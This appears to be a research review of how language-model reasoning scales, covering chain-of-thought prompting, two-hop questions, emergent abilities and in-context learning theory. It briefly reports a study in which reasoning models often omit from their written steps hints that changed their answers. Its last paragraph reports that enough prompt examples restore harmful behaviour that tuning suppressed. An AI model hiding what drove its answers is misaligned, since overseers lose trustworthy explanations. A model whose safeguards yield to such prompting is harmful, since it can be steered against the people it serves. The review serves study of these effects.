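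PaLM's GSM8K score nearly doubled between 62 and 540 billion parameters, both with and without written steps. Writing out steps roughly tripled the score at both sizes, so the benefit grew from 20 points to 39. This benefit first appeared somewhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters.

The InstructGPT models are weaker evidence about the effect of size, because Wei and colleagues had to assume their parameter counts. The largest, text-davinci-002, was also a newer version than the other three, with different fine-tuning data. The jump in scores between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters may therefore partly reflect better training. LaMDA and PaLM do not have this problem, and their scores rise less abruptly.

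Written steps helped little on problems that did not need them. On problems with a single operation, the largest PaLM model scored 94.1% both with and without steps. On MultiArith, steps helped more at 62 billion parameters (66 points) than at 540 billion (52.5 points), because the largest model could already solve 42% of the problems without them. Results on common-sense questions were mixed. Steps raised the largest PaLM model's score from 80.5% to 95.4% on judging whether sentences about sport are plausible, but only from 78.1% to 79.9% on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday life. The largest InstructGPT model scored 6 points lower on CommonsenseQA with steps.

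### Why steps did not help small models

Wei and colleagues report that small models wrote fluent working that did not make sense. The models also often repeated themselves or never reached an answer that the scoring program could recognise. On AQuA, a multiple-choice algebra test with five options, the smallest LaMDA model scored 23.5% without written steps and 8.3% with them. Guessing would score 20%. A model that always picked an option would have to be systematically wrong to score as low as 8.3%, so this one probably often failed to pick any.

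Arithmetic errors also limited the gains from written steps. UL2, a Google model with 20 billion parameters, gained less than 3 points from writing steps on each of three sets of relatively easy word problems. When Wei and colleagues had a Python program recalculate the equations in its written steps, its scores more than doubled, in one case from 19.1% to 42.7%. UL2 had apparently set up many problems correctly and then miscalculated. On GSM8K, the program raised its score only from 4.4% to 6.9%, so its main difficulty there was the reasoning itself.

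To find out what a larger model does better, Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by the 62-billion-parameter PaLM model. They attributed 20 to misunderstanding the problem, 18 to a missing step, and 7 to other causes such as repetition or invented facts. The 540-billion-parameter model corrected a substantial share of each kind. One problem asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and answered 8. In another, the smaller model did not add a $4 tip to a grocery bill.

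This analysis is suggestive at best. The researchers selected problems that the smaller model had got wrong, so the larger model could only match it or do better. They did not look for problems that only the smaller model solved. Still, the gains were spread over all three kinds of error, so it is unlikely that a single missing skill explains the smaller model's errors.

### What the written steps contribute

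Written steps could help by giving the model more computation before it answers, helping it access relevant knowledge, or letting it use one result in the next step. Wei and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by changing the examples in the prompt. In one version, the model wrote only an equation before its answer. In another, it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which adds computation without any content. In a third, it gave the answer first and the working afterwards. The table gives the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA model's accuracy in per cent.

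| What the model writes | GSM8K | MAWPS | Last letters | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 43.2 | 5.8 | 49.0 |
| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 50.1 | – | – |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 41.3 | 7.2 | 50.7 |
| Answer, then steps | 6.1 | 43.6 | 0.0 | 50.2 |
| Steps, then answer | 14.3 | 57.9 | 77.5 | 99.6 |

MAWPS is a collection of word problems that includes MultiArith. In the last-letters task, the model joins the final letters of two names, so that "Amy Brown" becomes "yn". The coin task describes who flipped a coin and who did not, and the model must determine whether the coin is still heads up.

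Writing dots before the answer did not help, so extra computation alone is not enough, at least for a model that has never learned to use dots. Writing the reasoning steps after the answer did not help either, although it would have brought up the same knowledge. The benefit comes from having the intermediate results in the text when the model produces its answer. Writing only an equation was enough for some of the easier problems but not for GSM8K, where the hard part is turning the story into an equation.

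The exact wording of the examples generally mattered less. When two other team members wrote their own working for the same eight problems, the GSM8K scores were 15.5% and 17.6%. With solved problems from GSM8K's training set, the score was 12.6%. On coin flips, however, one colleague's examples lowered the score from 99.6% to 71.4%. Two team members could not write examples that got models to reverse a list of five items, while a third wrote some that worked perfectly.

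Written steps also let large models solve longer problems than their examples showed. In one test of PaLM models, the examples joined the last letters of two names, and the models then had to do the same with four. Without steps, they almost always failed. With steps, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.2%, the 62-billion one 13.4% and the 540-billion one 63.0%. The examples showed the whole procedure, so the models did not have to discover it, but the larger ones were better at carrying it through the extra steps.

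### Prompting for steps without examples

If the eight examples taught the model how to reason, it should do poorly without them. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, replaced them with the sentence "Let's think step by step." After the model wrote its steps, they sent the whole text back to it with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer is" to get a final answer. The figures are percentages for text-davinci-002.

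| Prompt | MultiArith | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight examples, direct answer | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| No examples, "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight examples with steps | 93.0 | 48.7 |

The one sentence achieved most of what the examples did, so the model must already have been able to write useful steps, and both kinds of prompt mainly got it to write them. The largest version of PaLM improved similarly, from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K.

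Other phrases also worked if they asked for reasoning. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% accuracy on MultiArith, and starting the answer with "First," gave 77.3%. "Don't think. Just feel." gave 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%, about the same as adding nothing.

Some of the baseline scores depend on how the model was asked for its answer. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, adding "Let's think step by step" seemed to raise accuracy from 12.7% to 54.8%. But a baseline that low mostly means that the model was not answering yes or no. When Kojima and colleagues used a different phrase to ask for the direct answer, the model scored 54.3%, and the benefit disappeared. The wording of the request for an answer hardly affected the mathematics results.

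Kojima and colleagues also compared 17 models with 0.3 billion to 540 billion parameters. Accuracy on the mathematics problems rose slowly or not at all with size when the models answered without written steps, but rose steeply with them in the GPT-3, InstructGPT and PaLM families, though again only in the larger models.

### BIG-Bench Hard

Mathematics problems are a narrow test of reasoning. Suzgun, Scales and colleagues (2022) assembled a broader one, BIG-Bench Hard, by selecting 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. The 23 include working out dates, evaluating logical expressions and following objects as people swap them. The main criterion for choosing a task, among those listed in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), was that no model had yet beaten the average human rater on it.

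Every task in the set was therefore one that models had failed without written steps. Suzgun and colleagues reported that, with written steps, PaLM beat the average rater on 10 of the 23 tasks, and OpenAI's Codex, a model trained on computer code, did so on 17. Models had been failing many of these tasks because they had to answer immediately, so testing them without written steps had underestimated their abilities.

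*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses in BIG-Bench Hard. Eight of the tasks have only two possible answers and five more have at most five, so guessing scores well. Some tasks can be solved by a trick. For example, in a task on recognising shapes from drawing commands, three commands of a certain type always mean a triangle. Most problems are short and take only a few steps. By early 2025 the best models scored over 90% on the test.

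Kazemi and colleagues replaced each task with a harder one of the same kind, and kept revising until two Gemini models both scored below 70%. The best general-purpose model then averaged 9.8%, and the best model specially trained to reason in long written steps averaged 44.8%. These are harmonic means, which are lower when performance is uneven: a model with 90% on one task and 10% on another would get 18%, not 50%. The scores are from early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current models. But general-purpose models can write steps too, so the gap shows that training in how to use steps made a large difference by then.

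### The fall of the size threshold

That kind of training also changed what small models can do. In its 2025 report on R1, DeepSeek described fine-tuning six smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them worked solutions that R1 had written. This is known as distillation. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 83.9% of a set of competition-style mathematics problems considerably harder than GSM8K. In 2022, models of that size had done worse on GSM8K when they wrote steps than when they did not.

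The threshold of 100 billion parameters was therefore a fact about models that had only been prompted to write steps. A network with 1.5 billion parameters has room for step-by-step reasoning in mathematics, but the pretraining and fine-tuning of 2022 did not put it there. Wei and colleagues had themselves suggested looking for ways to induce reasoning in smaller models. (Whether such thresholds reflect sudden changes at all is a separate dispute.)

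Model size still matters. On the 2024 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, the distilled models based on Alibaba's Qwen scored 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% with 7 billion and 72.6% with 32 billion. The two smaller models started from versions of Qwen specialised in mathematics, so the comparison is imperfect, but this difference should have favoured them.

The small models also depended on a large one, since they learned to imitate solutions from R1, which has 671 billion parameters. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to a 32-billion-parameter base model, it reached 47.0% on AIME, compared with 72.6% for a distilled model of the same size. Discovering good ways of reasoning seems to require a larger model than copying them does, although a longer run or a better training method might have narrowed the gap.

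### Two-hop questions

A model that answers immediately can carry out more than one step, because each forward pass goes through many layers. Researchers often study this with two-hop questions, which combine two facts. To complete "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", a model has to identify the singer as Stevie Wonder, who is the bridge between the two facts, and then recall that his mother was called Lula. A model that writes steps can put his name into the text and continue from there, while one that answers immediately has to find the name in its earlier layers and use it in later ones.

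In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024) looked for these two hops inside Meta's Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts covering 52 combinations of facts.

For the first hop, they took the model's internal state at the end of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and converted it into next-token probabilities, as the final layer normally does. They then checked whether the first token of "Stevie Wonder" was more probable than after a phrase about a different song, such as "the singer of 'Thriller'". For the second hop, they shifted the internal state in the direction that made "Stevie Wonder" more probable. If the model uses the bridge, its completion should become more like its completion of "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A prompt would pass each test half the time by chance. The table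 gives the share of prompts that passed each test at the best layer.

| Parameters | First hop | Second hop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| 13 billion | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| 70 billion | 0.78 | 0.61 |

On average, only the first hop improved with size, but results varied widely between kinds of question. When the prompt identified a country by its anthem and asked for its president, the 70-billion-parameter model passed the first test every time and the second 82% of the time. Yang and colleagues note that their finding agrees with earlier behavioural results from Press and colleagues (2023), who found that larger models know more single facts but do not get better at combining them.

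These tests measure the direction of a change, not whether the answer is right. They also examine only one route through the network, and a model might combine the facts in another way. Yang and colleagues therefore say their figures may be a lower bound.

The second hop may be difficult because it starts too late in the network. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found in *Hopping Too Late* that models work out the bridge at the last token of the phrase that describes it. The information then moves to the last token of the prompt, where the model looks up the second fact. If the bridge arrives only in the later layers, few layers are left for the second look-up, and those may not hold the fact. A model that writes the bridge down avoids this problem because it can start the second look-up from the first layer.

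### Removing the shortcuts

A model can answer a two-hop question correctly without making both hops. If asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, it may answer "United States" because her name often appears near those words in training text. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, found that for 85% of the two-hop questions in an earlier, widely used set about celebrities, the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one training document.

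They therefore built a new set of 7,232 questions whose subject and answer appeared together in none of 4.8 billion documents. They counted a question only if the model gave both single facts correctly, and dropped it if the model could still produce the answer with the subject removed. They also discarded any response that contained the bridge. With these precautions, models answering without written steps scored about a third as high as they did on a comparable set that lacked the precautions.

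Among the 41 models, GPT-4o answered 7.6% of the questions correctly without steps and 92.8% with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 8.4% without steps. The kind of bridge made an enormous difference:

| Bridge | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, no steps | GPT-4o, no steps |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| Year | 6.7% | 5.7% |

The low overall scores mostly reflect the mix of questions in the test. About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, because the filter removed most of the others. A different mix could have produced almost any average, so it would be misleading to conclude from these results either that models can combine facts internally or that they cannot. Yang and colleagues suspect that facts about the same country often appear together in training data, which would make them easier to combine, while a birth year and an Olympic host rarely appear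 together.

OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters, provides some evidence that real composition occurs, though rarely. Its developers have published all its training text in order, so the researchers could confirm that subject and answer never appeared together in it. In 12 of the 110 cases where the model knew both single facts at some point, it learned those facts first and only later began to answer the two-hop question.

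In every family, larger models did slightly better without written steps and much better with them. Without steps, GPT-4o scored 6.7 points higher than GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 2.4 points higher than Gemini 1.5 Flash. These gaps are small in absolute terms, but not relative to the low scores. All of these models date from 2024 and far stronger ones have appeared since, so the figures show a trend across model sizes at that time, not the limit of current models.

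### How the two trends compare

Both scores improve with size, but by different amounts on different tasks. On word problems, direct answering improved considerably, and the largest PaLM model solved 42% of MultiArith without writing anything. On two-hop questions it barely improved. One possible reason is that a word problem states all its numbers in the prompt, whereas a two-hop question requires the model to retrieve a second fact that it cannot look for until it has found the first. Another is recall, since MultiArith had been public since 2015 and a larger model may have remembered more of it. The two-hop test was designed to exclude this. (Experiments with invented facts, where researchers control everything the model has read, give a closer view.)

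With written steps, a model only has to get each step right and use it correctly. Suppose a problem takes five steps and each succeeds independently. A model that gets 80% of steps right solves 33% of the problems, and one that gets 95% right solves 77%. This effect of per-step reliability may be part of why scores with written steps rise so steeply with model size. It is also consistent with the errors that the larger PaLM model corrected, many of which resulted from one wrong or missing step.

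### Whether the written steps are the reasoning

People read a model's written steps as an account of how it reached its answer. Researchers call the steps faithful if that account is accurate.

In an early check, Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions in which LaMDA had reached the right answer on GSM8K, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two. However, sound steps do not necessarily reflect how the model reached its answer. The researchers also noted that a correct number is hard to reach by luck. On yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, models much more often reached a right answer through wrong steps.

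*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports that prompt examples with logically invalid reasoning improved performance on BIG-Bench Hard nearly as much as valid ones. This finding concerns the examples in the prompt, so it does not show that the steps the model then writes are unfaithful. Together with the results of Kojima and colleagues, it suggests that examples mainly prompt a model to write steps and do not teach it the logic.

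Comparing scores with and without steps gives a better indication of whether the steps are faithful. When the bridge in a two-hop question was a year, GPT-4o was almost never right without written steps and nearly always right with them, so the steps must have carried information the model needed. When the bridge was a country, it answered 84.5% of questions correctly without steps, so any steps it wrote may have presented an answer it had already found. Steps are therefore most likely to be faithful on problems the model cannot solve without them.

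A model's written steps can omit something that influenced its answer, even when the model needs those steps to reach it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written steps only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models were trained to reason at length. Reinforcement learning made the steps more faithful at first, but the improvement levelled off well short of full disclosure.

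In these tests the model did not need written steps to use the hint, because adopting a suggested answer takes hardly any computation. The results are therefore compatible with the two-hop findings. A model has to write out a long calculation if it cannot do it internally, but a simple influence on its answer need not appear in the text. As larger models can do more in a single forward pass, more of their reasoning could also happen without being written down.

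## Whether improvement with scale is sudden, gradual or reversed

In several of the model series above, small models scored near chance and then scores rose steeply from one size to the next, as with GPT-3's three-digit arithmetic. Such jumps could mean that something new appears in a network at a certain size. They could also come from how researchers score answers or how few models they train.

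### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". For a task with examples in the prompt, this meant that models scored no better than chance up to some size and well above chance beyond it. They added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend from smaller models.

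Two of their examples come from tests described earlier. The ability to do three-digit addition and subtraction appeared in the GPT-3 series at 2.3 × 10²² FLOP of training compute, in the model with 13 billion parameters. Success on WiC, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, appeared only at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in the PaLM model with 540 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues had suspected that GPT-3 failed WiC because it processes text only from left to right, but PaLM does too, so more scale turned out to be enough.

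An ability can count as present while a model is still bad at it. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 model got under 10% of three-digit sums right, which counts only because a random guess almost never gives the right number. The definition also allows a slow rise after the first successes, so it leaves open whether the change is sudden. Wei and colleagues did not treat the thresholds as fixed. On one arithmetic test from BIG-Bench, the GPT-3 models rose above chance at about 2 × 10²² FLOP and the LaMDA models at about 10²³, and the researchers expected better training data to lower such figures.

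### How gradual improvement can look sudden

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that most of these jumps come from the choice of score. Suppose an answer is five tokens long, a model gets each token right with probability $p$, and the errors are independent. Exact-match scoring gives credit only if all five tokens are right, so the chance of success is $p^5$, as in the five-step problem above. A more lenient score counts the wrong tokens, which average $5(1-p)$ per answer.

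| Chance of getting each token right | Exact match | Wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001% | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 |

Each row has one fewer wrong token than the row above, but nearly all the gain in exact match comes in the last two rows. A small test exaggerates the effect. At $p = 0.3$, a model gets about one answer in 400 right, so it would usually score zero on a 100-question test and seem to lack the ability.

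Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition, using the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models that OpenAI then offered. When they scored outputs by exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same outputs by edit distance, roughly the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy also fell with the length of the answer about as fast as the formula implies.

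Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar pattern in BIG-Bench. At most five of its 39 scoring rules produced anything like a jump. In a set of cases that researchers had labelled by hand, two rules accounted for over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities: exact match, and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option has the highest probability. That share is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two rules. Their rescoring of LaMDA, whose outputs were public, is better evidence. The jumps disappeared when they replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between a model's probabilities and the right answer. They also produced jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a suitable score, and knew of no earlier reports of jumps in such networks.

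The formula turns a steady rise in $p$ into a steep rise in accuracy, but it doesn't explain why $p$ rises so fast. When $p$ goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the loss on each token falls from 0.69 to 0.11 nats. If the loss on digits fell only as fast as Kaplan and colleagues found for ordinary text, that drop would require a model about 60 billion times larger, so predictions in arithmetic evidently improved much faster than predictions of the average token.

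Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of the objection. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the loss on the right answer was already improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they noted that jumps also occur on classification tasks, which don't require a long answer to be entirely correct. A rise from 3% to 59% also matters to anyone who needs correct sums, even if another score improves more smoothly. The smoother score undermines only the inference that the network itself changed suddenly.

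### Thresholds in loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) defended the idea that abilities emerge, but stopped using model size to identify when they do, because smaller models trained on more and better text were overtaking older, larger ones. For example, Meta's LLaMA-13B used less training compute than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 but scored higher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects.

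Du and colleagues therefore compared scores with loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 datasets. Copies with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight datasets, including TriviaQA, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On MMLU, the similar Chinese test C-Eval, and GSM8K in English and Chinese, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2. Improvement began suddenly at that point but was gradual afterwards.

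Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval using the probability of the right option and the Brier score, to test whether the threshold came from the choice of metric. On both metrics, models did better than guessing only below the same loss. The Brier score improved earlier, but they showed that it can improve without the model gaining any knowledge. On questions with four options, a model that always puts all its probability on A has an average Brier score of 1.5, while one that always gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Lower is better, so the second model halves the score even though neither model uses the question.

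They suspected that the smooth LaMDA curves had the same flaw. By their calculation, only the largest LaMDA model beat the score it would have got by giving every answer equal probability, though they had to guess how Schaeffer and colleagues had scaled the numbers. Strict scores can make gradual improvement look sudden, but if their calculation is right, smooth scores can also hide a real threshold.

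The evidence is weaker for GSM8K, where Du and colleagues reported only exact match, so the objection about strict scoring still applies. The value of 2.2 is also specific to their training text and vocabulary, so a model trained on other data could cross the same threshold at a different loss.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Even when a model does much better than chance, its multiple-choice accuracy is only loosely correlated with training compute. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) attribute this to the steps that turn probabilities into a score. The model first gives each option a probability among everything it could write next. The researcher then rescales these probabilities so that the options add up to 100%, and marks the answer correct if the right option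 has the highest. For example, a larger model could give the right option five times the probability that a smaller model does, but still get the question wrong because it gives a wrong option an even higher probability.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right option | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Probability of the best wrong option | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Probability of the other two options together | 0.01 | 0.05 |
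| Right option's share after rescaling | 50% | 33% |
| Answer | Right | Wrong |

The researchers measured how much each scoring step weakens the link between score and compute, using five families of open models with up to 13 billion parameters and 12 multiple-choice tests. For every question, they calculated how closely the score correlated with compute across the models in a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the logarithm of the right option's probability. After rescaling, it exceeded 0.75 for only about 40%, and picking the most probable option weakened it further. Using the Brier score did not restore the correlation, although Schaeffer's earlier paper had used that score to make jumps disappear.

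A forecaster therefore has to predict the probabilities of the wrong options too. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options change together as compute grows. Their figures are also for single questions, and averaging over many questions cancels much of the noise. They cite Gadre and colleagues (2024), who found clearer trends after combining dozens of tests.

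### Many training runs of the same size

Nearly all of these comparisons use one training run per model size. Two runs with the same design and data can still produce different results, because the initial weights and the order of the data are random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) measured how much results depend on the seed.

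In one study, researchers trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. They varied either the number of layers or the width of each layer, and trained 200 networks with different random seeds at every size. At the smallest sizes, all the networks failed on the longer numbers. At many larger sizes, the results fell into two clusters, with some networks failing and others mostly succeeding. As size increased further, the share of successful networks and the average accuracy both grew gradually, but the most common result changed abruptly from failure to success.

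Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of training runs succeed at four successive model sizes, so the average rises in even steps. A researcher who trains one model per size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success. There is also a 39% chance that a larger model fails after a smaller one has succeeded, which would look like a reversal. The same caution applies to the jumps in the GPT-3 series, because one run at each size is not enough to tell whether a jump reflects a threshold or a lucky seed.

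The two clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, which changes continuously, so strict scoring did not create them. Highly successful networks did appear abruptly, first at three layers in one series and at a small minimum width in the other. Most runs succeeded only at sizes well above these minimums, so single runs tend to overstate how large a model has to be.

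Training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost too much, so the researchers instead took the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, replaced its last layers with random weights, and trained it further on news text mixed with MMLU practice questions. They did this with 80 random seeds for each mixture. With 5% practice questions, most models scored near 0%. With 10%, they split into a group near 0% and a group at 25% or more, and with over 20%, all of them scored around the level of guessing or better. The 1.5-billion-parameter version reached that level consistently with 10%.

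A score near 0% on four-option questions means the model usually failed to give a valid option. These models were relearning how to answer a multiple-choice question, which the original Qwen2.5 could already do, so the experiment provides little evidence about how knowledge or reasoning first appears. It does suggest that the MMLU threshold reported by Du and colleagues could partly reflect the answer format. However, their models improved from the outset on RACE, a reading test with a similar format.

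### Attention patterns behind the jumps

The experiments with many seeds show that some runs succeed and others don't, but not what the successful ones have learned. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the difference inside Pythia, a series of open language models with published copies from many points in training. They used five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds each.

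In one test, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers followed by the same sequence without its last number, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned to do this. At 160 million and 410 million parameters, all ten models did, and larger models learned it earlier on average. The probability of the correct number stayed very low for much of training, then rose sharply between two consecutive saved copies of the model, typically about 2 billion training tokens apart.

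To find out what had changed, the researchers examined the attention heads, the parts of a network that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded every head's attention pattern as the first copy with the ability processed the prompt. They then inserted one head's pattern into the last copy without the ability, leaving its weights unchanged, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. After repeating this for each head, they inserted the patterns of the 16 most effective heads together, which closed most of the gap between the two copies.

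Just before the jump, the model mainly lacked the right connections between tokens. Given those connections, it could already use the information. One attention head drew on the previous token and another on the token to be copied. This mechanism resembles the "induction heads" that other researchers have studied in constructed data. The team found similar jumps on three other tasks, including working out which of two people in a sentence receives something.

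The researchers confirmed the importance of attention in an artificial task where each output depended on 3 of 16 inputs. The loss normally stayed level for long stretches and then dropped. When they nudged the network's attention towards the right inputs during training, the level stretches disappeared.

All of these results come from models with fewer than 1 billion parameters on elementary tasks. Each jump was also measured on a single prompt. Performance on different prompts for the same task jumped at different times, so the average score over hundreds of prompts would rise more gradually. The loss may fall smoothly for the same reason. Michaud and colleagues (2024) proposed that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small, abrupt gains, and Baherwani and colleagues consider their own results consistent with that.

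Some researchers now want evidence from inside the network to settle what counts as emergent. In their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) in asking for a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability. On this view, an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence. Wei and colleagues catalogued 137 emergent abilities, and according to the survey, nobody has yet applied this test to most of them.

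### Scores that fall as models grow

Some scores fall as models get larger, which can be a sign that an ability is improving. When researchers flipped the labels in a prompt's examples, as described earlier, larger models scored lower against the true answers because they followed the examples more closely.

McKenzie and colleagues ran the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to collect tasks on which larger language models do worse. Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) then tested even larger models and, according to Zhao and colleagues, found that scores on most of the winning tasks fell at first and then recovered, in a U-shaped curve. A downward trend over a few model sizes is thus a poor guide to the next size, as is a flat one. Zhao and colleagues add that the causes of such curves are not well understood.

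Their own experiments offer one possible cause. They trained 250 small networks at each size to count from one number to another, and tested them on sequences twice as long as any in training. As they widened the networks, average accuracy fell and then rose again. The successful networks became more accurate throughout, but the share of networks that succeeded fell and then recovered. For example, if 80% of runs succeed with an average accuracy of 70% and the rest score zero, the overall average is 56%. If only half succeed, with an average accuracy of 80%, the overall average drops to 40%.

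Larger networks can also be more consistently wrong. Zhao and colleagues trained networks to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted two rules equally well. One rule moves the main auxiliary verb to the front, as English does, and the other moves the first auxiliary verb. They then tested the networks on sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where the two rules give different questions. Networks with three layers clustered around 70% accuracy. Most networks with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it every time.

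Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions. Berti and colleagues describe how scores may follow a U-shaped curve at one level of difficulty and an inverted U at another. The two can cancel out, so a test seems to show no progress even though performance at both levels is changing.

### What forecasters can predict

The objection about metrics is strongest for long answers that have to be entirely right. In those cases, forecasters can measure success on single tokens, or use a test large enough to detect rare successes, and extrapolate from the results. An accuracy of 0.24% on five-token answers implies that about 30% of tokens are right. If single-token accuracy is projected to reach 70%, accuracy on the full answers should reach about 17%. The weakness of this method is that it assumes the single-token trend will continue.

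Thresholds in loss and splits between seeds remain when models are scored continuously, so they are more likely to be properties of the models. Both limit forecasts. Loss is predictable, so once some models have crossed a threshold, a developer can estimate when others trained on the same data will cross it. But if all the models still score at chance, the developer cannot tell where the threshold lies. Fine-tuning may help in that case. Snell and colleagues (2024), as described by Zhao and colleagues, found that fine-tuning models on a task can make the ability appear at smaller sizes, which suggests that some smaller models have the capacity but have seen too few examples.

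Near a threshold, researchers can forecast the result of a single training run only as a probability. They can estimate that probability for small networks by training hundreds of them. A developer that trains one very large model has no such sample and must assume that the pattern among small networks still applies. Average scores over many tests can be predicted more reliably than any one ability, but they are less useful to someone who wants to know whether the next model will have a particular skill.

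## What theory says examples and written steps can add

Larger models gain more from examples in the prompt and from written steps, but test scores alone do not show how either helps. Theorists study this in idealised networks, where they can prove what follows from stated assumptions.

### Examples as evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treated few-shot learning as working out which familiar task a prompt belongs to. One of their examples is the prompt "Albert Einstein was German. Mahatma Gandhi was Indian. Marie Curie was". Short biographies often give a name and then a nationality. The two examples fit that pattern better than, say, a name followed by an occupation, so a model trained on many biographies should continue with "Polish".

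Bayes' rule describes how quickly such evidence accumulates. Suppose the right task has a prior probability of 1%, and each example is three times as likely under it as under the only alternative. The odds start at 1 to 99 and triple with every example, so after $n$ examples the probability of the right task is

$$\frac{3^n}{3^n + 99}.$$

That gives 21% after three examples, 45% after four, 71% after five and 88% after six. The examples only shift probability between tasks the model could already do.

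Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, used the same reasoning to derive a curve for the probability that a model gives to the correct next answer:

$$p(n) = \frac{(P^+)^{Kn+1}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn+1}\rho^-}{(P^+)^{Kn}\rho^+ + (P^-)^{Kn}\rho^-}.$$

Here $P^+$ is the probability of a correct answer under the right task and $P^-$ its probability under the alternative, $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the two prior probabilities, and $K$ measures how much evidence the model draws from one example. The curve below uses $P^+ = 0.9$, $P^- = 0.3$, $K = 1$ and the priors above.

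| Examples | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right task | 1% | 8% | 45% | 71% | 88% | 99% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 31% | 35% | 57% | 73% | 83% | 89% |

The curve is almost flat at first, then climbs steeply and levels off at 90%. A lower prior delays the climb without lowering the final level. If the prior were 0.1%, the model would need about two more examples to reach the same point. Arora and colleagues fitted the curve to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. They found that tuning had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour, but enough examples in the prompt still brought the behaviour back.

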